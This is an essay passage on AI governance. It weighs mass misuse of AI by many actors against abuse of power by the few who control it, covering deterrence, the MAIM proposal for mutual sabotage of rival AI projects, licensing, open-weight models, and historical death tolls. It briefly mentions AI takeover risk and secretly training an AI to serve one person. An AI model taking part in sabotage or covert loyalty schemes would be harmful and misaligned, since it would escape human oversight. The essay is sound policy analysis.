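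Still, attribution depends partly on how people get access to AI. When hackers used Anthropic's closed model in a campaign, the company was able to attribute it to a Chinese state-backed group it calls GTG-1002. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer would have had a record of their requests. Closed access could therefore support deterrence, though it does so by letting a company watch its users.

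An attack is generally easiest to attribute when a state carries it out openly, and a terrorist group that wants publicity may claim its own attack. A criminal gang tries to hide, but collecting its money can expose it. Lone attackers are often the hardest to find, because they have no accomplices to inform on them and no organisation for spies to join. The FBI did not publicly name Bruce Ivins as the anthrax attacker until 2008, almost seven years after the letters were sent, and by then he had killed himself.

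### What attackers can lose

The leaders of a major power have cities, armed forces and their own positions to lose. So do the leaders of a rogue state, however wild they sound. Waltz writes, "Rulers want to have a country that they can continue to rule." He points out that more than a quarter of Egypt's people lived in four cities and more than a quarter of Syria's in three, and he doubts that any government would risk losing such cities to destroy Israel.

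A criminal gang mostly wants money and the freedom to spend it. Killing thousands of people earns nothing and draws a much larger police response, so a gang has good reason to avoid it. The greater danger is that a gang causes more damage than it meant to, for example with malicious software that spreads beyond its target, or that it sells its tools to someone with worse intentions.

Terrorist groups differ in how much they have to lose. Hezbollah has territory, supporters and a sponsor in Iran, and the Islamic State governed cities at its height. Groups like these resemble weak states, and an engineered plague would kill their own people too. A small cult that wants the world to end has far less to lose. Lone attackers can lose their lives or liberty, but some expect to die in the attack.

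Even an actor with a lot to lose won't be deterred by a threat it doesn't believe. Waltz gives an example from January 1954, when the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, seemed to threaten massive retaliation even for mildly bothersome acts. That spring, communist forces still besieged and took the French base at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. A threat of military retaliation would be similarly hard to believe if a major power carried out a damaging cyberattack that killed nobody, because retaliating might start a far worse war. Threats against a weak rogue state are more credible, at least until it has nuclear weapons. Governments want to punish gangs and terrorists, but often can't reach those protected by another state. The threat of prison is credible to a lone attacker at home, but may still not deter them.

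An attacker can meet the last condition, weighing costs, without being a dispassionate strategist. Waltz cites the view that Arab leaders avoided inordinate risks simply because, like other rulers, they were "sensitive to costs". Most criminals probably are too, and so are many leaders of terrorist groups, even when their suicide bombers are not. The condition fails for Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

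Deterrence works best on actors who expect to survive and want to keep something. This describes most gangs and many terrorist groups as well as governments, so the usual division between states, which respond to threats, and everyone else, who does not, is too simple. But premise 3 requires only a small minority who are not deterred. In the earlier example of a million holders and a 63 per cent yearly risk of a successful attack, deterring nine out of ten would-be attackers would reduce the risk to 9.5 per cent, a large improvement but still a higher chance of disaster than most people would accept. Until now, the people who are hardest to deter have often lacked the organisation and expertise for a large attack. If Amodei is right that AI could supply the expertise, they would gain the most from it.

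### Deterring rivals and disarming rogue actors

*Superintelligence Strategy* is the best-known attempt to apply this division to AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI. They fear that one state might use superintelligence to dominate every other, and that the spread of AI systems skilled in hacking and virology would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe.

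Hendrycks and colleagues propose that great powers deter one another through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

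The proposed response to rogue actors is nonproliferation. Governments would track advanced AI chips, companies would protect their model weights from theft, and safeguards would stop users from getting help with weapons.

Hendrycks and colleagues pair the two policies because a threat consists of an intention and a capability. A great power will have advanced AI whatever its rivals do, so those rivals have to influence its intentions. Terrorists are hard to deter, so governments have to limit their capabilities. Great powers that deter one another also share an interest in keeping weapons from everyone else. Waltz observes that the Soviet Union, despite its hostility to the United States, strongly supported efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

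However, the two policies make conflicting demands on security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that AI projects would need enough protection to keep their models from non-state actors, but little enough that rival governments could still see their progress and sabotage them. This is possible because a major intelligence service has far more resources than a gang. But an employee who leaks the weights can defeat security against both, and a government that steals a model may not guard it well.

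### Whether threats of sabotage would work

Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line that states must not cross at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems develop their successors without human help. MIRI's main objection is that automation increases gradually, so a state could approach this line in steps too small to justify an attack. By the time anyone was sure that a rival had crossed it, there might be little time left to respond. Jason Ross Arnold similarly argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs the information from inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

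MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do enough damage to deter a rival. If someone corrupts a model's training, its developers can return to a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In exercises, players acting as the American and Chinese governments commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides carried on more slowly. Delay alone might not deter a government that believed it was competing for world domination or its own survival. To deter it, rivals might also have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would carry a much greater risk of war.

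Other critics question the incentives. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, argue that a state which stops its own project loses what it would lose to sabotage, so it might as well continue. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that there may always be somebody who does not. It also acknowledges that an unrestrained race would raise the risk of escalation.

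Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that many of these dangers come from the race to build superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also argue that deterrence does not need exact red lines. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem unwilling to test that threshold. Frontier projects would be hard to protect from sabotage because they rely on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are difficult to put underground. Protecting these data centres would take money and time away from research, so even a state that refused to stop would have to slow down.

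Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation and attribution of nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, because rivals would act before the dangerous system existed, and the fear of sabotage can discourage a government that doesn't know who the saboteur would be.

This is a fair answer, but it makes MAIM less like nuclear deterrence and more like a preventive strike, which Waltz thought seldom worked. He observed that a country can resume its programme unless the attacker destroys its potential completely, strikes again or occupies the country. In his view, Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear facility made Arab states more determined to build a bomb and more secretive about it. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold only for some years, until states can agree on inspections and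 enforcement. A threat that only causes delay might be enough if governments use the time to reach an agreement.

### Repression at home

If it worked, MAIM would limit one form of concentrated control, because no single country could use AI to dominate the others. It would do much less to protect people whose own government turned AI against them. States deter attacks on themselves and their allies, but they rarely threaten war over what another government does to its own citizens.

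Waltz argues that even Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda in the 1970s, responded to threats, since he stopped goading Britain once it seemed that British troops might come. But in the same sentence Waltz mentions that Amin "lustily slaughtered members of tribes he disliked". The prospect of British troops restrained him abroad while he went on killing at home. His caution abroad did not last either. In 1978 his army invaded Tanzania, and the Tanzanians drove him from power the following year. They went to war because he had attacked their country, though he had been killing Ugandans for years. If he had owned nuclear weapons, they might not have dared to march on his capital.

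One case can't show how often this happens, but the conditions for deterrence suggest it is a general problem. A repressive ruler is usually easy to identify, has a great deal to lose and may weigh costs carefully, but a credible threat is missing. Foreign governments can impose sanctions or cut off aid, but few will risk their own soldiers or cities for another country's citizens, and almost none will do so against a nuclear power. Successful deterrence between states can even make repression safer for the ruler by removing the fear of invasion. Amodei's ranking of authoritarian states above diffuse misuse is consistent with this asymmetry.

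The nuclear comparison also understates what AI could do for such a ruler. Waltz mentions the fear that nuclear states will become tyrannical, but he mainly answers the fear that they will lose control of their weapons. He says nuclear weapons are no use for keeping leaders in power or overthrowing them, because a faction in a domestic struggle would have nothing sensible to aim at. But AI can search messages, recognise faces and help to run a police force. A small group of states could therefore deter one another from attack for decades while each used AI to control its own population.

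*Against racing to AGI* also asks whether MAIM would concentrate power further and so help a small group take over with AI. That depends on how a government organises its part of the arrangement. If it put AI development under secret military control to protect it from sabotage, fewer people could notice or resist an abuse of power. International inspections might reduce that secrecy, but inspectors looking for a bid for world domination might not report, or even look for, a system that a government used to track its opponents.

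Citizens can deter their rulers in other ways. Voters can remove them, courts can punish them, workers can strike, and soldiers can refuse to fire. These threats are credible only while rulers depend on other people's cooperation. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside warned in their 2023 overview that AI could reduce the number of people a regime needs.

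## Theory: comparing expected harm from misuse by many and abuse by few

Deterrence fails against some lone attackers, and it rarely protects people from their own government. Restricting access to AI might therefore reduce the first danger while increasing the second. Supporters of restriction conclude that this trade-off is worth making, but judging it requires a common measure of the harm from attacks and from abuses of power.

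### A decision rule

Restriction lowers expected harm only if

(fall in chance of misuse × damage from misuse) > (rise in chance of abuse × damage from abuse) + cost to legitimate users

Misuse here means mass harm caused by one of the many people who could get the capability, and abuse means harm caused by the few who control it. All the terms in the comparison have to cover the same period and use the same unit, such as expected deaths per year.

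Suppose, using invented numbers, that without restriction there is a 0.5 per cent chance each year of an attack that kills 10 million people, and that restriction would cut that chance to 0.2 per cent. The fall of 0.3 percentage points prevents 30,000 expected deaths a year. If restriction also raises the yearly chance of a tyranny that kills 50 million people from 0.05 to 0.10 per cent, it adds 25,000 expected deaths, leaving a net reduction of 5,000. If the chance of tyranny rises to 0.15 per cent instead, restriction adds 50,000 expected deaths and does more harm than good.

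| | Expected deaths a year from attacks | Expected deaths a year from tyranny | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 50,000 | 25,000 | 75,000 |
| Restriction, chance of tyranny 0.10% | 20,000 | 50,000 | 70,000 |
| Restriction, chance of tyranny 0.15% | 20,000 | 75,000 | 95,000 |

The policy should be judged by how much it changes each risk, not by the total size of each risk. In this example, attacks cause twice as many expected deaths as tyranny before any restriction. Someone who looked only at those totals would call proliferation the greater threat and support the restriction. That choice would be right in the second row but wrong in the third.

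The verdict changes when the chance of tyranny rises by 0.06 percentage points. A tyranny in this example kills five times as many people as an attack, so, leaving aside what users lose, the chance of misuse has to fall by at least five times as much as the chance of abuse rises to avoid increasing expected harm. Nobody can estimate the yearly chance of a tyranny to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. For risks of roughly these sizes, the rule can show what the verdict depends on but can't support a confident verdict.

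The chance of abuse could also fall. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) wrote in July that his primary concern was authoritarian governments having more powerful AI than the United States. The Indian Express reported in *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* that he wants the US government to keep powerful chips from them. If that worked, those governments would be less likely to abuse AI, but American companies and officials would have fewer rivals.

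Losses to legitimate users can decide the comparison when the other terms nearly cancel. A 2025 forum post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, values each death at $1 million to $10 million, which includes the wider economic damage of a pandemic. At that rate, the 5,000 expected deaths that restriction prevents in the favourable case are worth $5 billion to $50 billion a year, or at most about 0.05 per cent of world output. Users could easily lose more than that. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that few studies have measured the economic value of open-weight models, so it relies on related research, including an estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2 per cent to national economies. That is far more than 0.05 per cent, but it covers all open-source software, not just open-weight models. If a rule withheld only a few of the most capable models, users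 would lose the difference in value between those models and the next best ones.

The benefit of restriction also depends on what other precautions are in place. Suppose better screening of synthetic DNA orders had already halved the chance of an attack to 0.25 per cent, and restriction then cut the remaining risk by the same proportion as before. Restriction would prevent 15,000 expected deaths instead of 30,000, too few to outweigh even the smaller rise in the chance of tyranny. Advocates of restriction overstate its benefit if they count attacks that a milder measure would have prevented.

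### Howard's case against licensing

Howard's essay began as a critical review of *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and discussed licensing their release and perhaps their development. In the rule's terms, he argues that such a regime would do little to reduce misuse and greatly increase abuse.

Howard argues that these models are general-purpose tools, like computers or pens, so nobody can guarantee that a user won't do harm with one. A developer that has to guarantee safety can therefore offer the public only a narrow, controlled service, while people inside the company still have the full, far more powerful model. If AI becomes extremely important, anyone who wants wealth or power will try to get full access. Some will use bribery, blackmail or theft. Others will train their own model, at a cost he estimated at about $100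 million, which any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could easily afford. Others will seek jobs at the AI companies or at the agency that issues the licences. The safety requirement would therefore deny the full model to people who follow the rules, but not to many of those with enough money or ruthlessness to get around them.

Howard expects abuse from several sources. Companies with full access could use their models to build better ones and pull further ahead. A company could also influence what people believe if they got their information through its secret model. The licensing board might become the most powerful body in the world. He thinks effective enforcement would require surveillance of personal computers, because volunteers could link their gaming computers over the internet to train a model together. He also doubts that a society could reverse these changes. In his reading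 of history, only violence undoes very large differences in power, and AI surveillance might make even violence useless.

Howard then considers two futures. If AI stops improving, licensing is unnecessary but does tolerable harm. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing puts it in the hands of a few. Either way, he concludes, licensing is a mistake. But in the second future he gives misuse less weight than abuse. An AI that could make a company stronger than any state could presumably also help a small group kill millions of people. Howard answers that "most people are not Bad Guys" and that experts everywhere, using the same models, would find and counter the threats. It's true that most people are not bad, but when enough people hold a capability, even a tiny fraction of attackers makes an attack likely. Relying on experts to counter the threats assumes that defence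 can keep up, which is least certain in biology.

His two main claims are also in tension. If models are so easy to copy and steal that licensing can't contain them, a few companies will struggle to keep a monopoly on them. Howard could reply that models would leak to criminals, governments and rich firms before they reached ordinary citizens, which is plausible. Restriction would then do badly on both sides of the rule, because it would fail to stop the worst actors and still disarm everyone else. But better security at AI companies might fix this just as well as open release would.

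Howard is more convincing about alternatives. He would regulate risky uses of AI, require disclosure when someone connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure, and secure equipment that an attacker would need, such as benchtop DNA printers. Securing those machines would be a big job, but it would be easier and less intrusive than policing every computer, and it would concentrate little power. Securing equipment helps only where an attack depends on scarce equipment, so it does little about software that attacks other software.

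A few weeks earlier, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) had made a shorter version of the case against concentration in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, a response to a public statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They argued that the history of technology suggests the greatest risks come from people who control a technology and use it to gain wealth and power. In their view, several signatories who ran AI companies were in an ideal position to do that, and the regulations these signatories were calling for would strengthen that position.

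Governments have killed far more people than terrorists have. But that record shows the total harm done by powerful people, and applying the rule requires an estimate of the extra harm that a particular restriction would cause. The companies in question were already powerful without a licensing scheme. Lazar and colleagues also wrote that people who use AI negligently, recklessly or maliciously are likely to cause serious harm well before an AI system does so on its own. Some of those people could be terrorists with a downloaded model, so this argument doesn't show that misuse by the many is minor.

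### Caplan on how long a tyranny could last

The example includes 50 million deaths from tyranny but no harm after that. A regime that lasted for centuries would do much more damage. The economist Bryan Caplan examined whether a regime could last that long in *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The worst regimes of the twentieth century were fairly short-lived, and in a 2005 post on the blog Econlib, Caplan called it the "deep question" whether that was inherent in totalitarianism or accidental.

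Caplan thinks these regimes could have lasted much longer if they had managed succession better. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died. Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers, and within a few years of Mao's death Deng Xiaoping was moving China towards a market economy. Caplan concludes that the new leaders made these changes because they were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, not because economic failure forced them to, as is commonly believed. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and the reforms began when conditions were comparatively good.

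These leaders had lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could protect its future leaders from such doubts by cutting off contact with the outside world, but it would then learn nothing from other countries and fall behind, until a stronger neighbour could remove it at little risk. If no free country existed, the elite would have nothing to compare their system with, and the regime could stagnate without becoming vulnerable. A world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would be nearly as stable.

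Caplan expects better surveillance to make less difference than one might think, because after Stalin the Soviet Union kept its people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. He worries more about technology that could solve the succession problem, such as brain scans or genetic tests to keep secret sceptics out of the ruling party, and medicine that extends the leader's life. He doesn't list AI, but software that searched every official's messages for signs of doubt might serve the same purpose as the scans and tests.

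Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within 1,000 years and then last for at least another 1,000. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 per cent if it falls to one. Caplan says these are guesses, but the gap between the last two suggests that a policy's effect on political unity could matter more than the size of the original risk.

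However, that gap doesn't measure the effect of a treaty. The number of countries could also fall to one because a dictator conquers the others, and such worlds push the 25 per cent figure up. A licensing rule in a single country doesn't change the number of countries. Caplan's argument applies most directly to plans for a world authority strong enough to keep dangerous AI from everyone, which would resemble the global governance that Bostrom thinks a vulnerable world might need. Caplan warns people who want countries to unite against catastrophic risks that unification itself might be "the greater threat".

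Bostrom suggested in a 2006 paper that a breakthrough in a field such as AI could let one country or bloc subjugate the rest. In his chapter, Caplan thought this very unlikely, because modern communications would stop the first mover from keeping its monopoly long enough. He expected proliferation to prevent a world tyranny, so a policy that kept the most capable AI in one country would remove that protection.

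Caplan observes that even in Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, the regime with the highest death rate, three quarters of the people were still alive after three years. He nonetheless suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. The harm depends heavily on how long the regime lasts, as a rough calculation shows. If a tyranny over 8 billion people makes each year of life worth a tenth less, and a death counts as the loss of 40 years, then each year of the regime does as much harm as 20 million deaths, and a century does as much as 2 billion. If the tyranny would last a century, raising the yearly chance of it by only 0.0015 percentage points would offset the saving of 30,000 lives from restriction in the example.

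Many people will object to valuing a less free life at some fixed fraction of a freer one. The same method would also make a plague that ended civilisation count as far worse, since it would include all the later lives that were never lived. And a vast harm can still be a small part of the comparison if it is unlikely enough. The overview *Stable totalitarianism* warns that such a regime could last indefinitely, but hesitates to place it among the very most important problems because it seems less likely than some other catastrophes. On Econlib (2008), Caplan wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility that crusades against other risks would end in totalitarianism, and that of all the threats in the book, only nuclear war gave him pause. His lack of concern about the other dangers helps to explain why he thought that efforts to prevent them might do more harm than the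 dangers themselves. Someone who thinks an engineered plague is much more likely than Caplan does could accept everything he says about succession and still favour restriction.

### Attempts to weigh both dangers

The Forethought research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines one form of concentration, the merger of all Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence into a single project. It considers how a merger would affect the race with China and the risks of AI takeover, misuse and abuse.

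A merged project would have fewer security systems that could fail and would probably get more help from the government, so its models might be harder to steal. But it would be a more tempting target, and attacks on it might come sooner. Forethought expects a merger to do more to stop weaker actors from stealing models than to stop China, which has the resources and the motive to try hardest.

The effect on power is clearer. With no competing projects, fewer outside experts could expose wrongdoing or notice that someone had secretly trained the AI to serve a particular person. The project would also have less reason to sell its best systems to the public and would be more closely tied to the American government. A good design could include checks and balances, but nothing would force the project to keep them, whereas a company that needs to sell its products to survive can't so easily stop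 selling them.

Forethought thinks a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it stresses how uncertain this is. It thinks the American government could protect several projects well enough to prevent proliferation, so a merger would reduce misuse only a little. One objection is that a thief needs to steal from only the least secure project. Forethought grants that the expected harm from AI takeover or from the spread of world-ending technologies might outweigh the harm from concentrated power. It doubts this but adds that "we haven't modeled it out".

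This gives critics of a monopoly some support, but it doesn't favour open weights. Every option in the note leaves the best models with a few well-guarded organisations. Forethought also thinks the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the number of projects. For example, a single project could do only the basic training and safety tests, then share models close to the best with private companies to adapt and sell.

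The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* addresses the choice between spread and restriction more directly. It estimates that releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world in which only closed models with good safeguards had this ability. It assumes that release would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed about 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would account for about 30,000 deaths a year. The rest must come from the increase above 0.1 points and from rarer but much deadlier outcomes, including a wave of copycat attacks. The estimate depends heavily on how many competent bioterrorists there are, which is very hard to know.

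The writer nonetheless thinks that publication would probably do more good than harm, mainly because outside researchers could use the models to study how to keep AI systems under human control. The writer mentions only in passing that greater public awareness might make a coup less likely. Without these benefits, the writer would consider publication harmful, and doubts that its other advantages are worth the $100 billion to $1 trillion a year needed to make up for the deaths. The post's figures therefore favour restriction if only misuse by many is counted.

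The post does not estimate how much restriction would increase abuse, but the decision rule gives the increase at which restriction would do more harm than good. If restriction saves 100,000 lives a year and a tyranny would kill 50 million people, restriction would have to raise the yearly chance of tyranny by more than 0.2 percentage points. If the tyranny did as much harm as 2 billion deaths, the threshold would be 0.005 points. The answer therefore depends less on the estimate of 100,000 than on how long a tyranny would last and how bad life under it would be, and judging how bad it would be is partly a moral question. The factual questions also need more research, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls for empirical studies of how much open models help malicious users and how much they spread power more evenly across the industry.

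### Whether late enforcement would be harsher

The rule compares restriction with no restriction, which assumes a government that leaves AI alone now will also do so later. The forum writer who defended concentrated power as the answer to offence-dominant weapons disputes that assumption. As training gets cheaper, the number of people a government would have to watch grows. Suppose a dangerous system costs $100 million to train today and the cost halves every year. At first, inspectors have to visit only a few companies with enormous data centres. After ten years, when the cost is about $100,000, they have to watch most businesses and universities. After twenty years, when it is about $100, they have to watch everyone with a computer. On this view, a government that tolerates early spread will later enforce restrictions that intrude on more people and work less well.

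Publication makes the problem worse because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a government that changed its mind would have to search for the copies. If a catastrophe would eventually force governments to act, the choice is between light control of a few companies now and heavy control of the whole population later. Early restriction might then prevent more abuse than critics say it causes.

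The weakness of this argument is that training costs fall whether or not governments impose early restrictions. Even if governments control the first few companies, ordinary computers will be able to produce the capability twenty years later. The writer recognises this and suggests two ways to keep control. Governments could keep expanding surveillance as training gets cheaper, or whoever first built a vastly superior AI could use it to remove everyone else's ability to make such weapons. Both would concentrate far more power than the licensing scheme that Howard attacks. Early restriction leads to a milder result only if people use the extra time to build defences, as Sastry and colleagues propose.

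Controls on the physical ingredients of weapons, such as Howard's DNA printers, might avoid this problem. People who favour early restriction reply that AI could make weapons so cheap and their materials so ordinary that governments would need to watch every laboratory and every order, which would be at least as intrusive as controlling the models. They may be right about some future weapons, but the forum post on open-weight models estimates that serious screening of DNA orders and customers could eliminate most of the risk from models that can only help amateurs.

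Howard agrees that full enforcement would mean watching personal computers. He sees this as a reason never to start enforcing, while the forum writer sees it as a reason to start early. They disagree because Howard thinks society can live with powerful AI being available to everyone. Governments will never need such harsh controls if he is right, but if he is wrong, they may impose them after a disaster, when voters are frightened and the technology is everywhere.

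A government can also correct a mistaken restriction more easily than a mistaken release, because it can allow a withheld model to be released later but can't undo a release. But restrictions can be hard to lift too, because the people who profit from them will defend them. Howard cites a comparison with leaded petrol, which solved a problem with engines but stayed in use for decades, despite less harmful alternatives, because it made so much money.

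### Common mistakes in the comparison

In 2000 the writer Robert Wright asked whether people would rather fear death from a biological attack or let international inspectors search their freezers for anthrax in the unlikely event that evidence pointed to them. Caplan calls this "best-case thinking". Wright compares a terrible attack with a polite, well-founded search and ignores the possibility that those who control the inspectors could become tyrants. Howard makes the opposite mistake when he compares companies more powerful than states with ordinary users who mostly mean well.

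Typical cases are misleading because a few extreme outcomes can account for most of the expected harm from either danger. If 99 attacks in 100 kill 1,000 people each and the other kills a billion, the average is about 10 million deaths per attack, the figure in the example. Nearly every attack would look minor next to a tyranny that kills 50 million. But the 50 million could also be an average, for instance if 19 abuses of power in 20 kill nobody and one kills a billion. A fair comparison uses the average for both dangers, including the rare disasters, or the worst case for both.

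Another mistake is to assume good faith on one side only. An advocate of restriction may imagine honest officials guarding the technology against fanatics, and a critic may imagine decent programmers struggling against greedy companies. The dispute over open-weight models in the summer of 2026 gave outsiders reason to doubt both assumptions. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta led an open letter warning that restrictions would concentrate capability in a few providers. The commentary *Cui Bono* points out that many of the companies behind the letter profit when customers run their own models, and that Amodei's alternative proposals, including tighter chip controls and action against the copying of closed models, would protect Anthropic's investment. These interests don't show that either side's argument is wrong. But an estimate of abuse has to allow for self-interested companies and officials,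 just as an estimate of misuse has to allow for the worst people who download a model. Amodei includes AI companies in his list of dangers, which he finds "somewhat awkward" as the head of one, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

An attack could itself lead to tyranny if a frightened public accepted emergency rule and the government never gave it up. Preventing attacks can therefore reduce both dangers, although people also treat them as alternatives, so that less of one always means more of the other. To warn against exaggerated fears of AI, Howard quotes the Nazi leader Hermann Göring's remark that people will do what their leaders want if told they are under attack, but a real attack with millions of dead would be far more persuasive.

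The chance that an attack leads to tyranny can change whether restriction does more good than harm. In the earlier example, restriction does more harm because it prevents 30,000 expected deaths a year from attacks but adds 50,000 from tyranny. If one attack in five led to emergency rule that became a tyranny and killed another 50 million people, the average death toll per attack would rise from 10 million to 20 million. Restriction would then prevent 60,000 expected deaths a year, more than the 50,000 it adds. In this example, restriction does more good than harm whenever the chance that an attack leads to such a tyranny is above about 13 per cent.

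Concentrated power can also cause misuse. Howard fears that a fight over who controls AI could set off the catastrophe that restriction is meant to prevent, and a single guarded project gives thieves one very valuable target. If an estimate of expected harm includes the tyranny that an attack might provoke, it should also include the attacks that might result from a struggle for power.

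## History: deaths caused by states and by non-state groups

History is the obvious source for estimates of how often each kind of disaster happens and how many people it kills. Critics of restriction often cite it because governments have killed far more people than terrorists have. The margin is so wide that even large errors in the figures would not reverse it. But terrorists have never had the capabilities that worry advocates of restriction, so it is harder to draw conclusions about AI from this history.

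### Killings by governments

The best-known total comes from the political scientist R. J. Rummel. His *20th Century Democide* estimates that governments murdered almost 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, more than four times the 38.5 million who died in battle. His term for this killing, "democide", covers genocide, massacres, deaths in forced labour and some deaths from bombing and blockade.

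Rummel worked from published estimates rather than from archives or graves. He collected more than 8,100 estimates from over a thousand sources, covering 219 regimes and groups. For each regime or group, he took the lowest and highest estimates as limits and chose what he considered a prudent figure between them. He then added up the results. He thought the true death toll could conceivably be near 360 million.

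Many historians distrust this method, because a middle figure is only as good as the estimates on either side of it, and many of those were guesses. Rummel admitted that his numbers for Mexico were little more than informed guesses. He thought the Soviet labour camps had probably killed almost 40 million people over some 70 years, but when the Soviet archives opened, historians found records of about 1.7 million deaths in Stalin's camps and colonies. The records leave out prisoners released when close to death, but even the historian Golfo Alexopoulos, who stresses this gap, estimates at least 6 million deaths.

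The total also depends on what counts as murder by a government. History of Information's *"Death by Government" 1900-1987 = 212 Million* gives Rummel's revised figure and describes it as the number of people killed by their own governments, but Rummel also counted foreigners, such as German civilians killed by British bombs. Most of the revision came from his decision in 2005 to add the famine of China's Great Leap Forward, which roughly doubled his figure for Communist China to 78 million.

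That famine is much better documented than most of the killings in Rummel's list. In 1958 Mao Zedong's government merged China's farms into communes and put millions of peasants to work making steel. Local officials were under pressure to report record harvests, so they exaggerated, and the state based its share of the grain on their figures. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959. Mao dismissed him and began a purge. Few officials then dared to report hunger, and China kept exporting grain while villagers starved.

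Demographers estimate the famine's death toll by comparing the number of deaths with the number they would expect in normal years. They have to reconstruct many of the deaths from later censuses and surveys because officials never recorded them. Estimates run from about 15 million to 45 million, and many are near 30 million. The historian Frank Dikötter, whose figure is at the top of that range, thinks 2 to 3 million of the victims died from torture, beatings or execution. Most of the rest starved, and historians disagree about whether to call that killing, since Mao did not set out to starve them. His intentions matter less for judging the dangers of concentrated control, because the famine went on for years after officials knew of it and nobody had the power to make him stop.

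### Deaths from terrorism

The Global Terrorism Database, which researchers at the University of Maryland compile mainly from news reports, lists attacks by non-state actors since 1970. It records roughly 410,000 deaths up to 2017, including those of attackers, or about 8,700 a year. Rummel's total averages 1.9 million a year. Even if his total is three times too high, governments killed more than 70 times as many people a year.

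Rummel's total includes the two world wars and the worst years of Stalin and Mao, all before the database begins, so comparing the same decades is fairer. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, caused 1.5 to 2 million deaths by most estimates. In Rwanda in 1994, soldiers, militias and civilians acting with the government murdered at least 500,000 people in about a hundred days, many of them with machetes. The rulers of these two small countries were responsible for about five times as many deaths as all the terrorists in the database.

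| Cause of death | Period | Approximate deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Killings by governments (Rummel's first total) | 1900–1987 | 170 million |
| Great Leap Forward famine | 1958–1962 | 15–45 million |
| Khmer Rouge rule in Cambodia | 1975–1979 | 1.5–2 million |
| Rwandan genocide | 1994 | at least 500,000 |
| All attacks in the Global Terrorism Database | 1970–2017 | 410,000 |
| Attacks of 11 September | 2001 | nearly 3,000 |
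| Aum Shinrikyo's two main sarin attacks | 1994–1995 | 22 |
| Anthrax letters in the United States | 2001 | 5 |

Part of the gap comes from how people use the word "terrorism". When a violent group grows large, observers usually start calling its campaign a rebellion or a civil war, and if the group wins, it becomes the government. Rummel adds the killings by Mao's guerrillas to those of the state they later founded. Even the deaths that researchers count as terrorism occur largely in places already at war. The Sahel, the region south of the Sahara, had more than half of the world's terrorism deaths in 2025, according to an index cited in *Terrorism after 9/11* (Khan, 2026).

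The attacks of 11 September 2001 (9/11) remain the deadliest terrorist attacks, with nearly 3,000 victims. In 2014 the Islamic State murdered at least 1,500 captured Iraqi recruits near Tikrit, and in October 2023 Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in Israel. Both groups governed territory at the time. Apart from 9/11, attacks in countries at peace have killed hundreds at most. The Bali bombings of 2002, for example, killed 202 people (Interaksyon, *The failure to stop 9/11 was a catastrophe*, 2026).

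Biological and chemical terrorism has killed very few people. Defence24's *Terrorists may use biological weapons* (2026) cites American intelligence data listing 415 attacks with chemical, biological or fissile materials between 1900 and 1999, hardly any of which caused many deaths. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant food in Oregon with salmonella, hoping to keep voters at home during a local election. They made 751 people ill and killed nobody. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people and killed five of them.

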